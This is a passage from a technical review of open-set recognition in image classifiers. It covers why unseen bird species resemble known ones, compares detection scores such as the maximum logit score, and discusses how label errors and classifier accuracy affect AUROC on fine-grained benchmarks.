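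| Unrelated image | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 71% |

The maximum logit score (MLS) is the logit for A in every row. Both MLS and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) are highest for the clear photograph of A, lower for the relative and far lower for the unrelated image. The MSPs of the clear photograph and the relative differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, but the small gap is not a problem in itself, because only the order of the scores matters.

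Unseen relatives are hard to reject because photographs of a known species vary. Both scores are lower for the poorly lit photograph of A than for the unseen relative, so any threshold low enough to accept that photograph also accepts the relative. With MLS, any threshold between 1.2 and 7.2 accepts both and still rejects the unrelated image.

A relative with pink legs and all four of A's traits would be even harder to reject. None of the four features depends on leg colour, so the relative's features would be (1, 1, 1, 1), the same as A's. Any rule based on these features that rejected the relative would also reject ordinary photographs of A.

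The example also shows why a network may not learn a feature that distinguishes the known species. Without the wing-bar feature, the network would still give class A a probability of 99.8% on a clear image of A. An image changes the weights less when less probability is left on the wrong classes. Here only about 0.2% is left, so clear images of A do little to teach the network the wing bar. If the network never learns that feature, it will represent the relative identically to A.

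(The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Training on A and B alone would give the network no reason to put weight on the hooked bill, since the two species share it.)

### The length of the feature vector

In the example, the feature vector of the clear A image has a length of 2, the relative's 1.73, and the unrelated image's 0.2. The unrelated image's vector points in the same direction as A's, so it can be distinguished only by its length.

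In an appendix, Vaze and colleagues examine how such differences in length arise. They trained a small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and measured the average length of the feature vectors for test images of those classes and of the four unseen ones. The lengths were similar at the start of training, but they grew much more for the known classes than for the unseen ones as training went on.

Their explanation comes from the loss. For an image whose correct class is $c$, it is

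$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -z_c(x) + \log \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_j(x)}$$

If the network classifies an image correctly, lengthening its feature vector widens the lead of the correct logit and lowers the loss. Doubling the features of the clear A image raises the lead from 9 to 18. If the network gets the image wrong, a longer vector raises the loss. Suppose an unusual photograph of B had the features (1, 1, 1, 1), which would give a loss of about 9. Doubling the features would raise the loss to 18, and halving them would lower it to about 4.5. Training therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of images that are easy to classify and shorten those of hard ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that images of unseen classes get short vectors because the network processes them like hard images.

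This supports the case for MLS, since softmax discards much of the information about the feature vector's length. In the same experiment, MLS separated known from unseen images noticeably better than MSP did, and the vector's length alone also worked well.

Vaze and colleagues made these measurements on everyday objects, so the results don't show how long the vectors of similar bird species are. But the explanation gives some reason to expect them to be long. Training lengthens a known bird's vector by amplifying the features that identify it, and the same amplification would lengthen the vector of an unseen relative with the same cap and breast.

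A result from Lang and colleagues fits this expectation. Their score based on the nearest training image is normally computed after rescaling every feature vector to the same length. Without this rescaling, the score became worse at rejecting birds and insects one hop away and better at rejecting plants and fungi seven hops away.

The invented example shows the same pattern. After rescaling, the unrelated image is at distance 0 from the clear A image, so the score can't reject it, while the relative is at about 0.52. Without rescaling, the unrelated image is at 1.8, but the distance of the poorly lit A also rises from 0 to 0.8, close to the relative's distance of 1. Length helps to reject distant images, but it also varies among photographs of known species, which can hide the small difference between a species and its relative. This explanation is incomplete, because MLS depends on length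 and still did better than either version at one hop.

### Missing familiar features

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed a more general explanation, the familiarity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, classifiers that use a score such as the maximum logit score (MLS) detect unseen classes mainly by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An unseen object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so even its highest logit is low.

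Dietterich and Guyer counted the active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. On average, images of the known classes raised about ten features above a fixed level, while images of the four unseen classes raised only about six. This could explain why the feature vectors of images from unseen classes are shorter, but the missing features might belong to the background rather than to the object.

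To check, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats, buses and sofas. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class while leaving the background sharp. Any feature whose value changed had to depend at least partly on the object. For each image of a held-out class, they measured how much each of these features lowered the logit of the class the network had chosen, compared with an average image of that class.

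For the held-out image with the lowest MLS, these features lowered the logit by about 7.5 points. Of those points, 6.2 came from features that normally respond to the known object and count in favour of its class, and only 0.1 came from features that respond to an object and count against the class. The first group explained nearly all the variation in the score across all 857 held-out images.

Part of this result is expected, because a logit adds up evidence for a known class and should fall when that evidence is missing. The more informative finding is that the held-out objects lowered the logit very little by activating unexpected features that count against the chosen class.

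The held-out images with the highest scores are more relevant to similar classes. They activated the familiar features more strongly than an average image of the known class did, so they scored as more typical of that class than many genuine images.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should also make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by comparing blurred known objects with unblurred held-out ones. AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. A bird behind a branch may therefore score no higher than a bird of an unseen species. A system that must accept 95% of known birds needs a threshold low enough to accept many partly hidden ones.

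Lang and colleagues apply the idea to fine-grained classes, where classifiers tend to mistake a very similar new class for a known one with high confidence. They call this tendency the "familiarity trap". A photograph of a car lacks nearly every feature of a known bird, while a new species in the same genus may lack only one or two.

The hypothesis also implies that missing familiar features should lower an unseen species' score more than added new ones. A species that lacks a known bird's wing bar should score somewhat lower than the known bird, while one that has all the known bird's features plus a red crest should lose little or nothing, unless the crest hides or disrupts a familiar feature. One could test this directly by using the bird attributes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to sort the unseen species by whether they lack traits of their nearest known relative or add new ones.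 Dietterich and Guyer's experiments use broad categories such as cats and buses, so they support the general mechanism more directly than its application to species.

Lang and colleagues tried to make unseen species easier to reject by training the network to name the species while penalising features that reveal the genus, family or order. They reasoned that with fewer shared features, a new species would have less in common with its relatives. On birds, this moved the average feature vectors of one-hop species further from those of their closest known relatives. AUROC at one hop rose from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects.

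They also tried the reverse, training the network to predict genus, family and order as well as species. This moved one-hop birds closer to their known relatives, yet AUROC rose to 69.3% for birds and 76.6% for insects. The area under the precision-recall curve favours the first method more clearly, at 69.1% against 65.9% for birds. Still, if shared features were the main obstacle, the reverse treatment should have lowered AUROC, and it didn't. The experiment shows that training can change how close a new species lies to a known one, but it only weakly supports the claim that changing this distance makes the new species easier to reject.

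### Where unseen images lie among the known classes

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question by plotting images according to their features. They took an ordinary classifier for each of their aircraft, car, butterfly and bird datasets, collected its feature vectors for known, held-out and unrelated images, and projected them onto a plane. They built the projection from known images only, so the unseen images could not influence it.

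In these plots, each known class forms a cluster. Unrelated images occupy a fairly compact region, and although a few overlap with one of the known clusters, the rest lie some distance away. Images from the held-out classes spread over a much wider area, and many lie right beside or inside the known clusters.

One would expect both patterns if the network responds mainly to familiar features. Unrelated images activate few of them, so their vectors are short and lie near one another even if the images have nothing in common. Held-out birds activate many of these features, in different combinations, so each tends to land near the known species it most resembles. The plots also suggest why outlier exposure helps with unrelated images but not with held-out classes. The auxiliary images surround the unrelated ones but miss much of the area where the held-out classes are spread.

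However, a two-dimensional plot can exaggerate the overlap. A feature vector from this kind of network has about 2,000 entries, and the projection reduces them to two. Because Zhang and colleagues built the projection from known images, it may also leave out directions in which a held-out species differs from all the known ones. Groups that overlap in the plot could therefore be separable in the full feature space. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their features probably came from that training rather than from learning to separate the known classes. The low rejection rates for held-out classes are stronger evidence of overlap than the plots, although they also depend on the scoring rule.

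### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from this mechanism. They argue that standard detectors fail because they don't measure what users want to know, which is whether an image belongs to a new class. Scores based on distances between features measure whether the image's features are unusual, while scores such as MSP measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Both kinds of score often indicate correctly whether the class is new, but neither is guaranteed to.

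Li and colleagues' simplest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of test images correctly. In a two-dimensional plot, the features it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. They tried to detect the dogs with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. This gave an AUROC of 53.7%. A network needs little more than a feature for fur to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs also have fur.

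The choice of score may explain part of this failure. Dietterich and Guyer also tested the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, with six known classes, and got an AUROC of 59.7%, compared with 88.3% for MLS on the same networks. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore do badly even when the features contain enough information to separate many unseen images from known ones.

Li and colleagues tried to separate these two problems with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to distinguish known from unseen images using labelled examples of both. Its inputs were features from networks trained on ImageNet. A real detector has no labelled examples of unseen images, so the oracle shows roughly how much usable information the features contain. Even the oracle made errors on the harder test sets. With features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the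 oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below 100% on new classes chosen to differ from ImageNet's in meaning but not in style. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

The best ordinary detectors performed much worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the particular unseen classes. When Li and colleagues used the unseen images to select the most informative directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unseen images made detection worse on others. In the bird example, even if the network had a feature for leg colour, the detector could not determine in advance that leg colour would distinguish the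 next new species.

Scores based on uncertainty can also confuse ambiguous images of known classes with images of new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier can be unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Similarly, a classifier could be unsure about ordinary photographs of two known bird species that are hard to tell apart, but quite sure about a new species that resembles only one known species.

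Li and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to reject unseen classes by training on examples of an "unknown" class. Their network had two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100 and compared the results with how similar the class names were in meaning. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the "unknown" class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

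This experiment is very small, and with only two examples of "unknown", the network could hardly have learned a general rule. A larger variety of examples would cover more cases. The network's errors are still relevant to fine-grained recognition, because the unknowns it missed were those that resembled a known class more than they resembled any training example of "unknown". If a bird classifier's "unknown" class contains furniture and buildings, most new birds will likewise resemble a known bird more than anything in that class.

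### How far the argument applies to fine-grained classes

The network that confused dogs with cats had only three known classes, and they were easy to tell apart. Vaze and colleagues had earlier argued that a classifier trained on many bird species can learn which features separate them. Their argument therefore partly answers Li and colleagues.

A classifier trained only on known birds learns some information that separates them from similar new ones. With MLS, AUROC was 79.3% on the SSB's harder birds and 68.0% on Lang and colleagues' one-hop birds, well above the 53.7% for dogs. The comparison with dogs is rough because that experiment used a different score.

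Dietterich and Guyer provide more direct evidence that the known classes determine how useful the features are. They chose ten classes from CIFAR-100 as known and ten others as unseen. A network trained on the ten known classes reached an AUROC of 75.7% with MLS. They then trained a second network on the same ten classes plus the remaining 80, and computed the score from the logits of the original ten alone. AUROC rose to 88.6%. The gain must have come from better features, because the score ignored the 80 extra logits and so could not benefit from unseen images being assigned to the extra classes. Some of the extra classes probably resembled the unseen ones, so the gain might be smaller if the training data included no similar classes.

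Adding known species to a bird classifier may therefore have two opposite effects. The network has to learn finer distinctions, which should help it reject unseen species. But each unseen species is more likely to have a close relative among the known ones, which makes it harder to reject. The CIFAR-100 experiment avoids the second effect by scoring only the original ten classes.

Li and colleagues' claim that a detector must rely on some assumption about the unknowns is better supported. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without one. Fine-grained recognition provides such an assumption, because the designers of a bird classifier can expect most of the difficult unknowns to be birds. This makes it reasonable to rely on features that separate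 bird species. It also suggests that an "unknown" class should contain other birds, if the designers can obtain pictures of them.

The assumption doesn't help with a new species whose distinguishing trait never varied among the training birds, and more photographs of the same known species won't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues make this point about methods that measure uncertainty in a network's weights. With unlimited images of the known classes, that uncertainty would disappear, yet unseen classes would still exist. In the pink-legged example, a million more photographs of dark-legged birds would make the classifier more confident about its known species, but leg colour still wouldn't help it tell them apart. Adding photographs of a few species with differently coloured legs would make leg colour useful for classification, so the classifier would have grounds to learn it.

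## When does a held-out class count as new?

A classifier can correctly reject a new class only if there is a rule for which images belong to the same class. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, then tested on a poodle and a Sphynx cat. If the classes are breeds, both test animals are new and the classifier should reject them, but if the classes are dogs and cats, neither is new and rejecting either would be a mistake. The photographs alone don't determine which rule applies. Class names would make the rule clear to a person, but a standard classifier receives only class numbers.

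Zhang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about coarse benchmarks. One earlier benchmark tests a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for cats, on leopards from CIFAR-100 and counts the leopards as unseen, so the answer "cat" is an error. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the classifier should instead extend "cat" to leopards. They point out that researchers who study subpopulation shift, where test images show new varieties of a known class, want classifiers to do this.

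### Why many similar classes make the rule clearer

If no two known classes differ in some way, the training labels can't show that this difference matters. A Labrador and a British Shorthair differ in size, snout, coat and many other features, and almost any one of these is enough to tell them apart. But all the dogs in the training set have the same label, so the labels give no evidence that differences between dogs matter.

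Among 100 bird species, by contrast, many differ only in the bill or the colour of the breast, so the labels show that such details distinguish one class from another. Each species also appears in many photographs, which show what can vary within a class. Vaze and colleagues mention pose, lighting, background and the animal's sex.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses birds, cars and aircraft because these datasets define their classes clearly, not because they are difficult. Zhang and colleagues likewise say of their own tests that if the known classes are individual bird species, a new species should count as unseen. A low score on such a test is therefore harder to dismiss as a dispute over definitions than a low score on leopards.

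Even with 100 species, some cases remain unclear, such as hybrids. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) suggest that a classifier trained only on lions and tigers should give each class a probability of 50% when shown a liger, a cross between the two. A rule based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would then probably reject the liger. The maximum logit score (MLS) could still be high, because both logits could be large.

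### The task decides which changes matter

Ahmed and Courville mainly argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is too broad to be meaningful without a specified task. Their example is a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A scene classifier should flag this as an anomaly, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed. Making the object classifier less certain because the bed is in a kitchen would make it biased.

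They also object to tests that take the unknowns from a different dataset, because low-level image statistics can be enough to tell some datasets apart. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) later supported this objection, finding that a simple model of these statistics detects changes in image style almost perfectly and that existing detectors easily mistake known classes in a new style for unknowns.

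Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time, so that each class is unseen once. For fine-grained tests they propose five subsets of ImageNet classes: 12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. They are motivated partly by wildlife monitoring, where a possible new species should go to an expert. But a classifier trained on five spider classes has much less evidence of what separates classes than one trained on 100 bird classes.

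In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) propose judging novelty by the images a classifier is intended to handle, which may be more varied than its training images. Their example is a classifier that separates sitting birds from flying ones and whose training images show sitting birds only in trees. It should accept a bird sitting on snow and reject a tree with no bird in it. A sitting bird of a species absent from the training images does not count as new for this task, but a species classifier should reject the same photograph.

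Kaur and colleagues would also reject photographs too dark or blurred to label. When open-set recognition is defined by class, poor image quality is not a reason to reject a photograph, because a blurred robin still belongs to the robin class.

Existing detectors often don't follow such a rule. Kaur and colleagues cite results in which five detectors, used with a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, caught only 23% to 42% of pictures of water or land without birds. This fits Lang and colleagues' suspicion that backgrounds make some unrelated images harder for a network to distinguish from known classes.

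### What the labels allow a classifier to detect

Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to define mathematically which new classes a classifier can detect. They start with a linear classifier and $k$ known classes. The images of class $i$ are scattered around a centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$, with the same normally distributed spread for every class. The semantic difference space contains every direction that one can build from the differences between these centres:

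$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_2, \; \dots, \; \boldsymbol{\mu}_{k-1} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k\}$$

The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to $\mathcal{S}$. Long and colleagues prove that if the centres of two classes differ only in the covariate space, the trained classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both. No score computed from those outputs can then separate them.

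Suppose three numbers describe a bird's bill, breast and legs, and the known species have centres at (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). These species differ only in bill and breast, so leg colour belongs to the covariate space. An unseen species at (1, 1, −1), which corresponds to the pink-legged bird in the previous section, produces the same outputs as the first known species.

The proof also explains why the classifier stops responding to leg colour. Its weights start at random values, so leg colour affects the outputs at first. Standard training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weights on the bill and breast recover because they help to separate the known species. The weights on leg colour don't help, so they shrink towards zero.

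With $k$ known classes, the semantic difference space has at most $k-1$ independent directions. The two pets give only one, which runs from the average Labrador to the average British Shorthair and combines all their differences. A set of 100 bird species can give up to 99, but more directions do not guarantee that the classifier will reject a new species. To be detected, the new species must differ from the known ones within this space and also receive a lower score than they do.

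The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that real photographs don't satisfy. Long and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models, but only under further restrictive conditions, and they describe the extension as conceptual. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof about how deep networks behave.

One experiment used 100 of ImageNet's dog classes to train two kinds of network. The first learned all 100 as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. The second learned the 100 breeds as separate classes. Both then had to reject 26 new breeds in one test and 20 new kinds of object in another. The table gives the AUROC with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score.

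| Unseen images | Trained on "dog" and 99 objects | Trained on 100 breeds |
|---|---|---|
| New dog breeds | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| New kinds of object | 81.1% | 95.2% |

None of the 15 detection methods exceeded 53.0% on new breeds when trained on a single "dog" class, but 13 exceeded 70% when trained on separate breeds. Near-chance performance is a failure only if the task is to recognise breeds. It is the right result if the task is to recognise dogs, since a new breed is still a dog.

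The networks trained on breeds were also better at rejecting other objects. Long and colleagues argue that such objects stand out because they contain no information about breeds. Another possible reason is that the first network's known classes included 99 objects, some of which may have resembled the unseen ones.

The two networks trained on partly different images, so their results are harder to compare. A second experiment avoided this problem by labelling the same images in two ways. The images show 300 kinds of object in five styles, such as paintings. With MSP, a network trained to name the objects detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 51.4% for a network trained to name the styles. When clip art was the unseen style, the object network scored 53.0% and the style network 84.5%.

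The object network detected some new styles much better than others. Its detection score was 80.4% on Quickdraw, a collection of rough line drawings, but it named only 14.5% of the objects in those drawings correctly. It barely detected clip art as new, but named 61.7% of the objects correctly. Long and colleagues conclude that generalising to new images partly conflicts with detecting them, as with the leopard.

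They recommend that benchmarks use unknowns that differ from the known classes mainly within the semantic difference space. By this rule, a new dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which was trained on many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The rule makes sense for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to what a system should reject. It would exclude the pink-legged bird from a benchmark, even though a birdwatcher would want to know that the species was new.

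### Where fine-grained labels break down

Even when classes are clearly defined, a photograph may not contain enough information to tell them apart. Some cars in the SSB's hard group, for example, differ from a known car only in model year. If the manufacturer changed nothing visible between those years, no method can tell from a photograph that the newer car belongs to an unseen class. The classifier's 97.1% accuracy on known cars doesn't show that it can make this distinction, because that test includes no unseen cars. Aircraft should be less of a problem, since Vaze and colleagues describe all the variants as visually distinct.

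Labels can also be wrong. Van Horn and colleagues (2015) found errors in about 4% of the labels in Caltech-UCSD Birds, the dataset behind the SSB's bird test. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), which reports this figure, introduced a corrected version that leaves out birds belonging to none of the dataset's 200 species. It has 119 fewer training images and 133 fewer test images. If a system rejects one of the birds that don't belong in the original dataset, the benchmark may count a correct decision as an error. *GIST* (2023) also reports that some photographs in the dataset show two species. If one species is known and the other unseen, neither accepting nor rejecting the photograph is clearly right.

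A short calculation shows how much such errors can matter. Let $A$ be the AUROC with perfect labels, $\varepsilon$ the share of supposedly known test images that really show unseen classes, and $\delta$ the share of supposedly unseen images that really show known ones. If the mislabelled images score like others of their true group, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 50\% + (1 - \varepsilon - \delta)(A - 50\%)$$

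With both shares at 4%, a true AUROC of 80% would appear as 77.6%. This drop probably overstates the effect, because many wrong labels only confuse one known species with another.

Wrong labels in the test images can't account for the whole drop in AUROC on the SSB's birds, from 88.3% in the easy group to 79.3% in the hard one, though they might be more common among lookalikes, which people also find hard to tell apart. If the two groups were equally difficult, about 23% of the hard group's images would have to show known species. That group contains 68 of the 200 species, so these errors alone would amount to about 8% of the dataset, twice the error rate found. The calculation leaves out label errors in the training images, which could train a network to accept an unseen species.

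ImageNet's labels for wild animals are worse. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study in which researchers and ecologists checked 13,450 images from 269 classes, most of them wild animals. They found that 12% of the images were mislabelled, including more than 90% in some classes, and that many classes were ambiguous or overlapped. Relabelling cannot fix an overlap, because the same animal may correctly belong to both a known class and an unseen one. However, the SSB uses the same known images in its easy and hard ImageNet tests, so errors in their labels would lower both scores and could not by themselves create the gap between them.

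Sex and age cause a different problem. A female mallard looks more like the females of several other duck species than like a male mallard. The SSB's similarity measure can understate this resemblance because it averages each species' attributes over all its images. Suppose the males of a known species have red caps, those of an unseen species have blue caps, and the females of both have streaked breasts and no cap. If half the birds are male, the frequencies of red caps, blue caps and streaked breasts are (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the known species and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the unseen one. The similarity is then only 0.5, even though the females are identical.

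In this example, a classifier might reject every unseen male and do no better than chance on the females. If half the images show males, its AUROC would be about 75%. The species would look moderately hard overall, which hides the difference between the sexes. Vaze and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Hard or impossible?

Long and colleagues offer a separability probe to tell whether a low score reflects missing information or a weak detector. The probe is a linear classifier trained on half of the unseen images and an equal number of known ones. It works like Li and colleagues' oracle, but is meant for checking benchmarks.

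The table shows results for a network trained on ImageNet, alongside the best of ten ordinary detectors.

| Test images | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| NINCO, a set of new classes | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB, hard ImageNet classes | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs of known classes | 58.9% | 66.5% |

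Long and colleagues think the first two tests are too easy to separate strong detectors. The hard SSB classes are difficult but mostly possible to detect, since the features contain far more information than any detector uses. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, the probe scored 96.3% and the best detector 72.7%.

ImageNet-V2 has by far the lowest score, but it contains no new classes, so an open-set system should accept its images. The new-class sets in this table therefore give little support to Long and colleagues' claim that some benchmarks include practically undetectable unknowns. Their own experiment with the single "dog" class is better evidence for it.

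Because the probe trains on labelled images of the unknowns, it may just learn to recognise those classes. A stricter version would train on some unseen classes and test on others.

A high average AUROC can also hide impossible cases. If 50 of 1,000 equally large unseen classes were indistinguishable from known ones, with an AUROC of 50%, and the other 950 averaged 99.3%, the overall average would still be 96.8%. One could look for such classes by training an ordinary classifier to separate labelled photographs of each unseen class from those of its closest known relative. If the classifier failed on fresh photographs, the photographs probably lack the necessary information or the labels are unreliable. If it succeeded but the probe failed on a network trained only on the known classes, the problem would be what that network had learned.

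Long and colleagues did not run the probe on the SSB's birds, cars or aircraft, but the AUROC scores on those sets give a rough upper limit on the share of hard images that come from unseen classes that look exactly like known ones. Such a class should have an AUROC of around 50%, somewhat more or less depending on which known class it resembles. The hard cars average 82.2%, so even if the classifier perfectly separated all the other hard cars from the known ones, only about 36% of the hard images could come from such classes. The same calculation gives at most about 41% for birds and 35% for aircraft. The true shares are probably much lower, because the classifier is unlikely to be perfect on the rest.

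## Does a more accurate classifier reject unseen classes better?

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers usually reject unseen classes better. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this for weak and ordinary classifiers, but the link is weaker among the most accurate ones. If most lookalikes differ visibly from the known classes, a network that learns the known classes better might also reject more of the lookalikes. Equally, a network could fit its known classes so closely that it fails to reject unfamiliar images.

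### The correlation

Vaze and colleagues first trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks, using the same small network for each. The methods were an ordinary classifier that rejects images with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), ARPL, and a version of ARPL that also trains on "confusing samples", artificial examples that stand in for unseen classes. The benchmarks were handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. They split each benchmark into known and unseen classes in five different ways.

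Across these results, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, so a straight line fitted to the points accounts for about 90% (0.95²) of the variation in AUROC.

Some of the correlation between accuracy and rejection probably reflects the datasets rather than the classifiers. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart and an unseen digit is easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Pooling results from the two datasets would produce a correlation even if making a classifier more accurate on either one did not improve rejection.

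A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the known classes fixed. Vaze and colleagues took networks of several designs, all trained to classify the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and tested them on the easy and hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and rejection of unseen ones was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones, so accuracy accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation, respectively. One vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but it had previously been trained on some of the "unseen" classes.

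Within the ResNet family, the correlation between accuracy and rejection was 1.00 on the easy classes and 0.99 on the hard ones. These networks differ mainly in depth, so size, accuracy and rejection rise together. The correlation therefore can't show whether accuracy itself improves rejection.

### The calibration argument

To explain the link, Vaze and colleagues turn to calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should name 70% of images correctly among those to which it gives a top probability of 70%. If $y$ is the true class and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, perfect calibration means that

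$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \mid \max_k p_k(x) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A network that minimised the usual training loss on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, because that loss is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the true ones. Vaze and colleagues assume that networks with fewer test errors come closer to this ideal, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign of an error. They expect it to be a better sign of an unseen class too.

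The formula covers only images of known classes, so the last step doesn't follow. Suppose a bird classifier is 99% confident about each of 100 photographs of known species and names 99 of them correctly, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those species. It could still be 99% confident about each of 50 photographs of an unseen species, and so give all 50 a wrong name.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

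Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of known images either. A classifier with 80% accuracy that gives every image a top probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP is the same for every image and so can't rank them. The correlation between accuracy and unseen-class rejection is therefore better evidence that the two are linked than the calibration argument meant to explain the link.

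### Misnamed images lower the score

Part of the link has a simpler explanation. A classifier tends to give low scores to known images that it misnames, and these are easy to confuse with images of unseen classes. AUROC averages over all known images, so with a closed-set accuracy of $a$ it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \, A_{\text{right}} + (1 - a) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC when the known images include only those the classifier names correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC when they include only those it misnames.

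*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both parts on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. With MSP, $A_{\text{right}}$ was 90.7% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 67.7%. At those values, a classifier with 76% accuracy has an AUROC of 85.2%, and one with 86% accuracy has an AUROC of 87.5%. The second scores 2.3 points higher because it misnames fewer images, even if it is no better at recognising that a class is new.

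This effect depends on the score. For GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images, $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ were both 89.7%, so correcting misnamed images would by itself change nothing. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the two values tend to rise and fall together from one network to another, so the share of misnamed images only partly explains why some networks reject better.

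### A stronger baseline

Vaze and colleagues used the correlation to re-examine the ordinary classifier that earlier papers had used as a baseline. Those papers reported an AUROC of 57.7% for it on TinyImageNet, a figure taken from a 2018 paper whose published code trained every model for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training for 100 epochs raised the AUROC to 68.9%.

Standard image classification techniques brought further improvements. The table shows the main steps, all with the same small network. The first row uses MSP, and the others use the maximum logit score (MLS).

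| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random cropping, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, scored with MLS | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

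Vaze and colleagues chose the settings for the image changes and label smoothing using only closed-set accuracy. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across these experiments. They left the ensemble out of their comparison with other methods, so the new baseline is 83.0%. Almost all of the gain comes from training, since MSP reaches 82.7% on the fully trained network.

The new baseline undermined many earlier claims of progress. OSRCI, the method from the 2018 paper, trains on generated images that stand in for unseen classes. It had beaten the reported baseline on all six standard benchmarks, but when Vaze and colleagues gave both methods the improved training, the baseline beat OSRCI on all six. On TinyImageNet, ARPL with confusing samples had seemed to lead the baseline by more than 20 points, but with equally good training it trailed by half a point. Averaged over the six benchmarks,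 ARPL with confusing samples and the baseline differed by 0.03 points.

Specialised methods may still help. OpenHybrid, which learns how the features of known images are distributed, had a higher published score on CIFAR-10 than the new baseline, 95.0% against 93.6%, although it was trained for 10,000 epochs. Earlier papers often didn't report closed-set accuracy, so readers couldn't tell how much of a method's lead came from its approach to unseen classes and how much from a better-trained classifier.

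The table also shows that accuracy and AUROC don't rise in a fixed ratio. Doubling the training time and changing the schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Warm-up and label smoothing together raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.8.

Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, which is 100% for the correct class, with a mixture. In the form given by Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, the target for class $k$ among $C$ known classes is

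$$y'_k = (1 - \varepsilon)\, y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{C}$$

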